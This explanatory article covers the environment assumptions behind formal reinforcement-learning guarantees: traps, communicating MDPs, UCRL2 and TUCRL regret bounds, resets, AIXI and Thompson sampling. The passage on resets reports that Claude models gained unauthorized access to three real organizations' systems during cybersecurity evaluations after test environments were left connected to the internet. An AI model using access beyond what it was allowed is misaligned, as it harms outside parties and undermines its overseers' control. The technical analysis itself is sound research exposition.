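# Environment assumptions in formal AI safety results: ergodicity, recoverability and observability

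## Environments, traps and what a guarantee assumes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn from reward. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Many theorems about safe or optimal AI use this setting. They show that an agent of a certain design will eventually act as well as possible, will avoid disaster while it learns, or will let people correct it.

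Every formal safety theorem of this kind holds for a stated class of environments, and three conditions on that class are common. *Ergodicity*, as the word is often used, means that the agent can get from any situation to any other. *Recoverability* means that an agent that switches to the best policy, no matter when it switches or what it did before, regains almost all the value it could have had. *Observability* means that the agent sees everything about its current situation that affects what happens next. Real settings often violate these conditions. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a driver cannot see around a corner. How useful a theorem is outside its stated class depends on which condition its proof uses and at which step.

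### The Heaven or Hell problem

A small example shows why a guarantee needs some assumption about the environment. An agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a state that gives reward 1 at every step, the other to a state that gives reward 0 at every step, and the agent can never leave either state. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two actions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives an early version with two possible worlds that differ only in which action leads to the rewarding state. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) restates it as a decision process with three states.

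*Regret* is the reward an agent loses, counted from the start, against a reference policy that begins in the same place. Here the reference policy has the right answer and collects T over T steps. The lower bound on the agent's regret takes three lines:

1. Let p be the probability that the agent picks action 1.
2. If action 1 leads to heaven, the agent's expected regret is (1 − p)T. If action 2 does, it is pT.
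3. These two numbers add up to T, so the larger of them is at least T/2.

A coin flip attains T/2 exactly, and an agent that always picks the same action loses all T in one of the two worlds. Theorists usually call a class of environments learnable when some algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, written o(T), so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Heaven or Hell is not learnable. A better algorithm would not help because, as Osband and Van Roy point out, the agent may already know the entire structure of the problem except which world it is in. It learns this after its first step, when it can no longer use the information.

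Hutter contrasted the Heaven or Hell example with sequence prediction, where a forecaster's outputs have no effect on the sequence. In sequence prediction, the error bounds depend on only one property of the true environment, its complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that generates it). Once actions change the environment, there is no useful bound in terms of complexity alone. He also gave a milder case, in which only one of N possible outputs ever earns a reward and the agent has to try them in turn. The search can take N − 1 unrewarded steps, which may be an enormous number, but that loss stays the same however long the agent continues, whereas the loss in Heaven or Hell keeps growing with T.

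### Environments, policies and horizons

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent sees the state, like a robot that moves between numbered rooms and can read the numbers. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state, as when several rooms look alike and have no numbers. A *general environment* is any rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history of interaction. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes one, which no finite set of states can reproduce, that gives a reward of 1 when the agent correctly outputs "prime" or "composite" for the number of the current timestep, and 0 otherwise.

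Heaven or Hell is an MDP, the simplest of these classes. The agent can observe all three states and still make an irreversible mistake, so a proof that assumes full observability may still need to assume recoverability.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on the history so far. In an MDP, it is often enough to use a *stationary* policy, which depends only on the current state, such as "in room 4, turn left". *Discounting* gives later rewards smaller weights. Under geometric discounting, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ for a fixed γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

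The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of future steps beyond which less than a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, it is 459 steps at every point in the agent's life. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows horizons that grow, partly because people tend to become less short-sighted as they get older. For example, if step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), then at step 1,000 half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps, and at step one million it lies in the next million. The distinction matters because some theorems hold for a constant horizon and fail for a growing one, or the reverse.

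The argument above still holds with discounting. If the discount weights add up to 1, Heaven is worth 1 and Hell is worth 0 whatever the discount, so the expected loss is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds.

### How connected an environment is

Osband and Van Roy conclude that, without resets, any algorithm with regret below order T requires some constraint on how the states connect. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) sets out the standard constraints of this kind in MDP theory, then chooses the broadest one that its regret bound can use.

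| Class | Condition | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Every stationary policy keeps visiting every state | After any action, a random draw picks the next room |
| Unichain | Every stationary policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps visiting, and may leave others behind for good | The same, after a start-up state that never recurs |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | Two rooms with a door between them, and the option of staying put |
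| Weakly communicating | One closed set of states is communicating, and every policy eventually leaves all other states for good | The two rooms, plus an entrance hall that everyone must leave at once and nobody can re-enter |
| Multichain | None of the above: some states may be unreachable from others | Heaven or Hell |

Recurrent MDPs are both unichain and communicating. Unichain and communicating MDPs are all weakly communicating, but neither class contains the other. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) notes that the recurrent condition concerns *every* policy, while the communicating condition concerns *some* policy. This makes the recurrent condition much more restrictive in practice. The two-room example is communicating but not recurrent, because the policy "always stay" never reaches the other room. For the same reason, any environment with more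 than one state and a "do nothing" action that leaves some state unchanged fails the recurrent condition.

Regret bounds can extend to weakly communicating MDPs because the best long-run average reward in these MDPs is the same from every state. A mistake can delay the agent, perhaps for a long time, but cannot lower the average reward it can still attain. In a multichain MDP, the best average may depend on the agent's current state. In Heaven or Hell, for example, it is 1 at the start and 0 after the wrong choice. Hell is a *trap*, a set of states that the agent cannot leave and where it cannot get high reward.

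Periodic resets from outside the environment also let an agent recover from mistakes. Suppose someone returns the agent to the starting state every H steps. An agent that chooses wrongly in the first episode chooses the other action in the second and every later one, so its total regret is at most H, a bound that does not depend on T. Theorems for agents that learn in episodes assume such resets, even when they never use the word "recoverable".

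The word "ergodic" can mislead here, because authors use it for conditions in different rows of the table. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state is reachable from any other under a suitable policy, which is the communicating condition. They describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Cohen, Catt and Hutter use the word the same way. Leike and colleagues use it to mean that the process returns to a starting state regardless of the policy, and Bartlett and Tewari also define it by what happens under every policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires that the process not be periodic (locked into visiting states at fixed intervals).

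A warehouse robot that can always drive back to its charger satisfies Moldovan and Abbeel's condition. It fails the condition of Leike and colleagues, because a robot whose policy is to park in a corner never returns. A proof that assumes the agent will visit every state whatever its policy therefore does not cover this robot, although both conditions are called "ergodic". "Communicating" is the safer word for the reachability condition.

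The term "multichain" has a milder version of the same problem. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) defines an MDP as multichain if at least one stationary policy has two or more separate sets of states it could settle into. The two-room example meets this definition because of the policy "always stay", even though nothing in it is irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for MDPs in which some states may be unreachable from others, which is the meaning that matters for safety.

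Moldovan and Abbeel argue that the communicating condition rarely holds in interesting practical problems, and they criticize authors for presenting it as a harmless technical assumption. They say that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

### Regret and asymptotic optimality

Bartlett and Tewari rule out regret guarantees for MDPs in general "unless we modify our criterion". Most work on general environments has modified it. Lattimore and Hutter proposed *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the agent's expected future reward to converge to the best obtainable from its current situation. In symbols, V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0, where h is the history so far, V\*(h) is the highest value any policy can obtain after h, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy π after h.

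Suppose an agent picked the wrong action and has been in hell for a million steps. Its regret is one million and rises by one at every step. Its distance from the best obtainable value has been zero since it arrived, because no policy earns anything from there. It therefore satisfies the criterion of Lattimore and Hutter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally".

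Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged in their original paper that even an agent that deliberately headed into an inescapable hell would count as optimal. They considered this an unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments, and saw the same problem in "probably approximately correct" algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs, which guarantee near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps. Hutter had earlier defended this way of counting errors, arguing that the agent in Heaven or Hell made one decision, without the information to make it well, so it is fairer to count one error than T lost rewards.

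That argument is reasonable for grading learners but poor for deciding whether to switch a machine on, because whoever relies on the machine bears all T of the losses, whether or not the agent was to blame. Leike and colleagues prove an asymptotic optimality theorem but advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" because it gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps.

An agent can also have low regret without being asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues describe an agent with two levers, one of which always pays 1 and the other always 0. If the agent pulls the bad lever on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it does so only 20 times in the first million steps and loses 20 units of reward, which is negligible regret. Yet at each of those steps its discounted future value falls short of the best by at least 1 − γ, so the gap never converges to zero. This failure of asymptotic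 optimality is harmless, but in an environment with traps an agent can be asymptotically optimal even after losing everything. A condition that rules out traps makes it possible to prove low regret from asymptotic optimality, and the formal version of recoverability is such a condition for general environments.

Definitions of regret also vary, so the one behind a guarantee needs checking. Plaut and colleagues point to a variant that compares the agent with the reference policy on the states the agent visited, and ignores whether the reference policy would have reached better ones. They describe this as regret relative to prior errors, and count it as another way of assuming that errors are recoverable. The agent in hell again counts as successful under this variant. In their own definition, the agent and the reference policy start from the same state and each follows its own path.

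### Ergodic rewards

A second, older meaning of "ergodic" comes from the mathematics of random processes. A process is ergodic in this sense when the average over time in one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Heaven or Hell is not ergodic in this sense. If a large number of agents each flip a coin to choose their action, half of them get a reward of 1 forever and half get 0 forever, so the average across agents is 1/2 at every step, but each agent's average over time is either 1 or 0.

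Baumann, Noorani and colleagues argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) that the standard objective, expected reward, can be the wrong one when the average across many runs differs from the long-run average of a single run. Their opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip (99% of 90) and the safe one 80, so the direct route is better for a single trip. But a robot that always takes it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, and its average over an endless run is zero because it is eventually destroyed.

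The example supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because the problem comes from scoring one trip at a time. Expected reward over a longer run already accounts for the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes, and the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. Rewards on the direct route even satisfy a weaker condition that Baumann and colleagues define, *asymptotic* reward ergodicity, which requires only that the two averages agree in the long run. They prove that a finite process has this property if it is not periodic and settles into a single set of states. The destroyed state is such a set, and both averages converge to zero. Reward ergodicity therefore does not guarantee safety, since a process can have this weaker form of it because every run ends in the same trap.

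The other example makes the better case against expected value. A gambler stakes everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. Almost everyone ends up near zero, while a shrinking minority holds the gains. Expected and typical growth differ because gains and losses multiply. This is a different problem from irreversibility, since no single toss is ruinous and a long enough run of heads would always restore the fortune.

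The two meanings of "ergodic" are related because the theorem about a single set of states links the connectivity of a process to the averages of its rewards. But connectivity of an MDP concerns which states the agent could reach by changing its policy, while ergodicity of rewards concerns what happens under a given policy. In most safety theorems that assume an "ergodic" environment, the word refers to connectivity.

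### Three kinds of assumption

Plaut and colleagues group the ways of avoiding the Heaven or Hell problem by their assumptions. Most work assumes that all errors are recoverable, whether through a communicating MDP, periodic resets or a definition of regret that does not penalize the agent for earlier errors. A smaller body of work allows for irreversible errors and gives the agent prior knowledge to avoid them, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy that is always safe. The least common approach lets the agent ask a *mentor*, a trusted policy such as a human, to choose or demonstrate an action.

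In Heaven or Hell, the agent would lose less if it could leave hell, and it would avoid the loss entirely if the actions were labelled or if it could ask one question of a mentor who knows the answer. Plaut and colleagues favour using a mentor when the stakes are high, arguing that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They also acknowledge that their approach is not immune to the problem. If the mentor cannot tell the two actions apart, the T/2 bound against the best policy still holds, and a guarantee of matching the mentor ensures only half the reward on average.

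## Regret bounds that need every state to be reachable

The standard example of a theorem that assumes errors are recoverable is the regret bound for UCRL2 (upper-confidence reinforcement learning). Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps in any communicating MDP, even though it initially knows only which states and actions exist. Several earlier regret bounds held only in recurrent MDPs, a much narrower class.

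### How UCRL2 chooses actions

UCRL2 follows a principle that theorists call *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. When the data leave several possibilities open, the agent acts as if the best of them were true. The algorithm works in episodes, but here an episode is only the stretch between one plan and the next, and nobody moves the agent when it ends. Each episode has four steps:

1. For every state and action, the algorithm computes the average reward so far and the share of times that each next state followed.
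2. It draws a confidence region around each estimate, with a width proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. For an action that the agent has never tried, the region includes every possible reward and every possible next state. An MDP counts as plausible if all its rewards and transition probabilities lie inside these regions.
3. Among the plausible MDPs, the algorithm finds the one that offers the highest long-run average reward, together with a policy that nearly attains it. To do this, it runs a standard planning method with one change: at each step it shifts as much probability as the region allows towards the most valuable next state.
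4. The agent follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. Then it plans again.

Because of this doubling rule, the agent rarely changes its plan. With 10 states and 2 actions, it makes at most about 370 plans in a million steps.

Optimism works well when mistakes are temporary. The agent acts on a favourable model and either collects a high reward or, if the model is wrong, gets data that shrink the confidence region, so it eventually stops making the same mistake. But those data help only if the agent can get back to where the better rewards are.

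### The diameter and the two bounds

Jaksch and colleagues measure how long getting back can take with a quantity they call the *diameter*, D. For any two states, take the policy that travels from the first to the second in the shortest expected time. The diameter is the longest of these times over all pairs:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps to reach s′ from s under policy π].

If a warehouse robot's worst trip is from the farthest shelf to the charger, and the fastest route takes 40 steps on average, then the diameter D is 40. An MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite. The best long-run average reward, ρ\*, is then the same from every state, and the regret after T steps is Tρ\* minus the reward the agent has collected.

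Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, with S and A at least 10, D not too small for that many states, and T at least DSA, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least

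0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

The proof of the lower bound uses many copies of a two-state machine. In each copy, the agent stays in a state with reward 0 until a random move takes it to a state with reward 1, and another random move later takes it back. Each move has probability 4/D per step, except that one action in one copy has a slightly better chance of reaching the reward-1 state. The agent has to find this action among roughly SA/4 candidates, which takes a long time when D is large because moves are rare.

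The lower bound also grows as an environment gets closer to having a trap. If D reaches T/(SA), the largest diameter the theorem allows for a run of T steps, the lower bound becomes 0.015T. The loss is then proportional to the length of the run, even though the agent could in principle reach every state from every other.

The two bounds differ by a factor of about √(DS). *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses confidence regions that account for the variance of the data to reduce the upper bound to order √(DΓSAT), up to logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The result still assumes a communicating MDP.

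### Where the proof uses the diameter

The proof compares the average reward that the optimistic model promises with what the agent actually earns.

With high probability, the true MDP is among the plausible ones, so the optimistic average is at least ρ\*, apart from a small planning error. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the model overestimates the policy's reward. Part of this comes from wrong estimates of the rewards themselves, and D plays no role there. The rest comes from wrong estimates of where actions lead. If the model puts too much probability on a good next state, the cost depends on how much better that state is than the one the agent really reaches. For each visit, this cost is at most

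(error in the transition probabilities) × (range of state values) / 2.

The proof relies on D to bound the range of state values. From any state, the agent can reach any other in at most D steps on average, and then continue as if it had started there. The reward per step is at most 1, so the agent loses at most D in expected reward on the way. The first state's value is therefore at least the second's minus D. The same argument holds in the optimistic model because the planner can always choose the true transition probabilities, so no trip takes longer there than in the real environment.

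The error in the transition probabilities shrinks like √S/√N, and the doubling rule ensures that using outdated estimates increases the bound by only a constant factor. Summed over all visits, the 1/√N terms total at most about 2.4√(SAT). Multiplying by D and √S gives the DS√(AT) in the theorem.

If the agent cannot get from the poorer state to the richer one, the argument about the trip fails, and the range of values has no bound. The confidence regions still shrink, but even a tiny error about where an action leads can now cause an unlimited loss of reward.

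### An untried action that leads to a trap

An agent in a state called home has two actions. It can stay, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or pull a lever it has never pulled. Pulling the lever gives no reward and moves the agent permanently to a second state, where every action gives a reward of 0. The best policy is to stay, so ρ\* = 0.5 from home.

Suppose UCRL2 runs here with δ = 0.05, and the agent stays whenever the two actions look equally good. They do at first, because both confidence regions are wide enough to include the maximum reward of 1. The lever's region will include 1 until the agent pulls the lever. The algorithm replans after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The actions still tie after step 128, but by step 256 the upper limit for staying has dropped to 0.88, so the agent pulls the lever on step 257.

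By step one million, the agent has earned about 499,900 fewer units of reward than it would have by staying, and the gap grows by 0.5 with each further step. Its calculations were correct, and more data about staying would only have made the lever look better by comparison.

The agent can never get from the trap to home, so D is infinite and the theorem gives only an infinite bound on the regret. Suppose instead that the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping the trap at each step. The diameter D is then 1,000, each pull adds about 500 to the regret, and the theorem applies. But the guarantee is weak, because the bound falls below T, the most that any agent could lose in T steps, only after about 270 billion steps. The constant 34 contributes to this long wait, but D alone multiplies it by one million.

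An agent that never experiments would be safe here, but it would do badly in a world where the lever leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. This is Heaven or Hell with a third option of standing still. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds".

### States that the agent can never reach

The diameter can also be infinite because the list of states may include some that the agent can never enter, which is harmless. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall with a single hole in the middle is a valid screen image, but no sequence of moves leads to it from a full wall. Designers often include such states by accident, since listing only the reachable ones takes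 considerable knowledge of the environment.

These states cause problems only because of how UCRL2 handles missing data. When it has no data about a state, the algorithm assumes that the state gives the maximum reward and that each action has a small chance of leading there. The agent therefore keeps trying to reach the state, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested a version of the algorithm that treats transitions it has never observed as impossible, with extra rounds of exploration at intervals to check that assumption.

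Bartlett and Tewari replaced the diameter D with the span of the *bias*, written sp. The bias of a state is the extra total reward that the agent collects under the best policy by starting there instead of at a typical point of its long-run routine. The span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias. It is never larger than D and can be much smaller. For example, if the farthest room in a building is 1,000 steps away but every room gives the same reward, D is at least 1,000 and the span is 0. In a weakly communicating MDP, the span is finite even when D is infinite.

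Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, requires an upper bound on the span as input. The bound lets it reject models in which some state the agent has never seen is both hard to reach and enormously valuable. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a version that needs no such bound, but Fruit and colleagues found a major flaw in its proof. Fruit and colleagues add that an accurate bound on the span may be no easier to obtain than a list of only the reachable states.

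Their own algorithm, TUCRL, needs neither. At step t, it allows for a transition to an unvisited state only if the agent has tried the action at most about √(t/SA) times. With 10 states, 10 actions and a million steps, the limit is 100 tries. Beyond the limit, the algorithm treats the transition as impossible, but the limit rises with t, so it checks again from time to time. Its regret is of order D_C√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T), up to logarithms, where the subscript C restricts each quantity to the states the agent can reach. An early phase, when regret may grow linearly in T, adds a further term.

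Fruit and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi problem with 500 states, 100 of them unreachable. UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. Without the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed about equally well. The researchers had shrunk the confidence intervals to 1% of their theoretical width, so the experiment illustrates the difference between the algorithms but doesn't confirm the size of the bounds.

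The abstract presents TUCRL as an algorithm for "any finite Markov Decision Process", but the theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This allows unreachable regions of any kind but rules out reachable traps. In the lever example, the agent has never tried the lever, so TUCRL still treats a move to the unvisited state as possible, assumes that this state gives the maximum reward, and pulls the lever. Knowing the span would not help either, because in one plausible model the lever gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to home, and that model has a span of 0.

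### What the agent must know and what it cannot learn

Fruit and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could achieve a regret bound that depends on the span without knowing the span, and suspected that this might be impossible. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) showed that it is possible. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates differences in bias between states from the data and uses them to rule out models that are too optimistic. The algorithm runs in reasonable time, and its regret is of order √(sp·S·A·T), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies once T exceeds the fifth power of the span, which is 3.2 million steps for a span of 20.

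The span itself is much harder to learn. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper bound on it for every MDP. The proof uses two nearly identical MDPs whose best average rewards are 1/2 and 1/2 + ε. This small difference changes which policy is best and raises the span from 1/2 to an arbitrarily large value. There is therefore no limit on how long an algorithm might need to prepare if it had to measure the span before acting.

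| Algorithm | MDPs covered | Prior knowledge of the span | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (Jaksch and colleagues) | Communicating | None | DS√(AT) |
| REGAL (Bartlett and Tewari) | Weakly communicating | An upper bound | sp·S√(AT) |
| TUCRL (Fruit and colleagues) | Any finite MDP in which the agent can always return to its starting state | None | D_C√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T) |
| PMEVI-DT (Boone and Zhang) | Weakly communicating | None | √(sp·S·A·T) |

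Unreachable states can weaken regret guarantees even when there are no traps. In a communicating MDP, the regret of UCRL2 eventually grows only with log T, at a rate that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when some states may be unreachable. In their example, the agent can either take a certain reward of 1/2 per step or try an action that gives no reward but has probability ε of leading to a state where it can average 1 per step. If ε is 0, that state is unreachable and each try loses the agent a reward of 1/2.

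An algorithm with logarithmic regret when ε = 0 can try to reach the better state only about log T times. If ε is actually 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 1,000 tries to succeed once, and log T reaches 1,000 only when T has more than 400 digits. Until then, the agent keeps losing about half a unit per step. If it can try √T times instead, it needs only about a million steps. So an algorithm that doesn't know whether the better state is reachable must either accept regret that grows faster than log T or risk linear regret for a time exponential in D. Fruit and colleagues recommend the first, because a guarantee that holds only after exponentially many steps is of little use.

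The restriction to weakly communicating MDPs persists in more recent work. For example, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) assumes it for every result. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) is an exception, since it studies general MDPs, including those with traps. But its learner has a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any state and action on request. The learner can sample the lever's outcome a thousand times without entering the trap, so a bad action uses up one sample and doesn't limit what the learner can try next. The result concerns how many samples the learner needs to find a good policy, not how much reward an agent loses when it must continue from whatever state its actions lead to.

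### How resets replace reachability

Resets give an agent in the real environment some of the same protection. With a reset every H steps, the value of a state is the reward that the agent can still collect before the next reset, which is between 0 and H. Being wrong about the next state therefore loses the agent at most H in reward, however the states connect. H replaces D in the proof, which no longer needs an argument about travelling between states.

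In the lever example with H = 100, the agent loses at most 50 in each episode where it pulls the lever. If it pulls the lever in 20 episodes before it learns from the data to stop, it loses at most 1,000 in total.

One can also model a reset as part of the environment by including the step number in the state and adding a transition back to the start. The agent can then return to the start from every state it can reach, which is the condition TUCRL needs. Fruit and colleagues point out that many standard test problems, such as Atari games, satisfy this condition because they reset. They also note that unreachable states are not a problem when the horizon is finite, because the agent directs its exploration at states it can reach in the time available.

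This works only if the reset restores everything that affects later rewards. Restarting the algorithm is not enough. Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 periodically to handle an MDP that changes a limited number of times. Each restart discards the algorithm's old data but leaves the agent in its current state, so the regret bound still contains D and requires every version of the MDP to be communicating.

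Developers could train agents only in settings where every error is recoverable, such as simulations that are easy to reset. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations in deployment, where nobody can reset the world after a mistake.

Resets can fail during testing too. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during evaluations. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Starting a new run can restore the test environment, but it can't undo what happened to an outside organization. A guarantee that limits the loss from any mistake to one episode would not have covered these runs.

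## Agents that become optimal in any computable environment

The regret bound for UCRL2 holds only when the agent sees the state and can reach every state from every other. Leike and colleagues proved a convergence theorem that needs neither condition. The environment may depend on the whole history, have hidden states and contain traps. The agent only needs a countable list of candidate environments that includes the true one, and this list can contain every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The agent uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it picks a candidate at random, in proportion to how plausible the candidate is, and acts for a while as if it were true. Its expected future reward then converges to the best obtainable from its current situation, but low regret also requires recoverability.

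### Why AIXI can stop exploring

The theorem responds to a problem with an older agent, AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is *Bayesian*. It starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each candidate environment ν, and after each observation it raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the observation well. Its overall prediction is the weighted average of all the candidates,

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν,

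which theorists call the *Bayesian mixture*. AIXI's candidates are all the computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. A policy with this property is *Bayes-optimal*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper limit of a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments with the same weights. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

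Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this, and Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key to his proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can collect a reward of 0.5 at every step, or give up one step's reward to pull a lever. The lever may never work, or it may start working at some step, after which a single pull permanently raises the reward to 1. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to a lever that never works, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to one that starts working at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. Pulling is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 1% chance of working. Each failed pull rules out all starting times up to that step, so after a failed pull at step 7 or later, the probability that the lever will ever work is below 0.8%, and the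 agent never pulls it again. If the lever starts working after that, the agent keeps collecting 0.5 per step when it could get 1.

This failure doesn't involve traps, since a wasted pull loses only half a unit. But a Bayesian agent can also fail to explore because its prior makes traps likely. Suppose a habit earns 0.1 per step, and the prior gives 95% to worlds where any departure from the habit leads to hell and 5% to a world where it leads to a reward of 1 per step. Departing has an expected value of 0.05, so the agent keeps to the habit and gets no evidence about the alternative. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies priors that distort AIXI's behaviour. Leike and colleagues summarize the results as showing that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy, however poor, as long as the policy yields some reward.

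AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) concludes that these results undermine all existing optimality claims for AIXI.

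A *self-optimizing* policy converges to the optimal value on every history, including histories that other policies produced. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. This guarantee still helps with smaller classes, but not with the class of all computable environments, where AIXI doesn't converge to the optimal value even on the histories it produces itself.

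### Three forms of asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality requires the gap V\*(h) − V^π(h) to converge to zero. Histories are partly random, so this can mean different things.

| Form | What converges to zero | Large gaps it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 | Only finitely many |
| In mean | The expected gap at step t | Infinitely many, if their probability at step t shrinks to zero |
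| Weak | The average gap over the first t steps, with probability 1 | Infinitely many, if they take up a shrinking share of the time |

Strong optimality implies the other two. Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In one world, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches there, and because the agent is deterministic, it does so by some fixed step T. A second world is identical until T, but afterwards a long enough stretch of "down" raises the reward for "down" to 1 forever. With γ = 0.99, 29 steps are enough. The agent never chooses "down" for long enough to discover this,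 so its gap in the second world is always at least 1/4.

The proof does not cover agents that randomize. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t makes about 14 exploratory moves in the first million steps, and the number grows without limit. Yet exploration becomes so rare that it hardly lowers the expected reward at any particular step.

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. It acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits the history so far. With probability 1/t at step t, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. This works with geometric discounting because the bursts eventually become long enough to cover the effective horizon. It can't work when the weight of step k is 1/(k(k+1)), because the horizon then grows in proportion to t. To discover some rewards, an agent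 would repeatedly have to explore from step t to step 2t, which would take up a fixed fraction of its time.

None of these agents is a practical design. For any deterministic computable policy, there is a computable environment that predicts the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The best available alternative is an algorithm whose output improves as it runs and converges in the limit. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) constructs such an agent that is weakly optimal. Smaller classes of environments are less difficult. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their method for finite deterministic MDPs with rational rewards.

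### How Thompson sampling converges

The agent that Leike and colleagues studied repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment, ρ, from its current posterior (the weights after all observations so far).
2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon.
3. It updates the posterior on everything it observed and draws again.

The tolerance ε that defines the effective horizon shrinks towards zero over time. With γ = 0.99, the agent follows each sample for 459 steps when ε is 1%, and for 688 steps when ε is 0.1%. Following one sample for this long lets the agent complete long plans. Suppose half of the posterior weight is on a world where a 100-step detour is worthwhile. An agent that drew a new sample at every step would have only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of drawing that world 100 times in a row.

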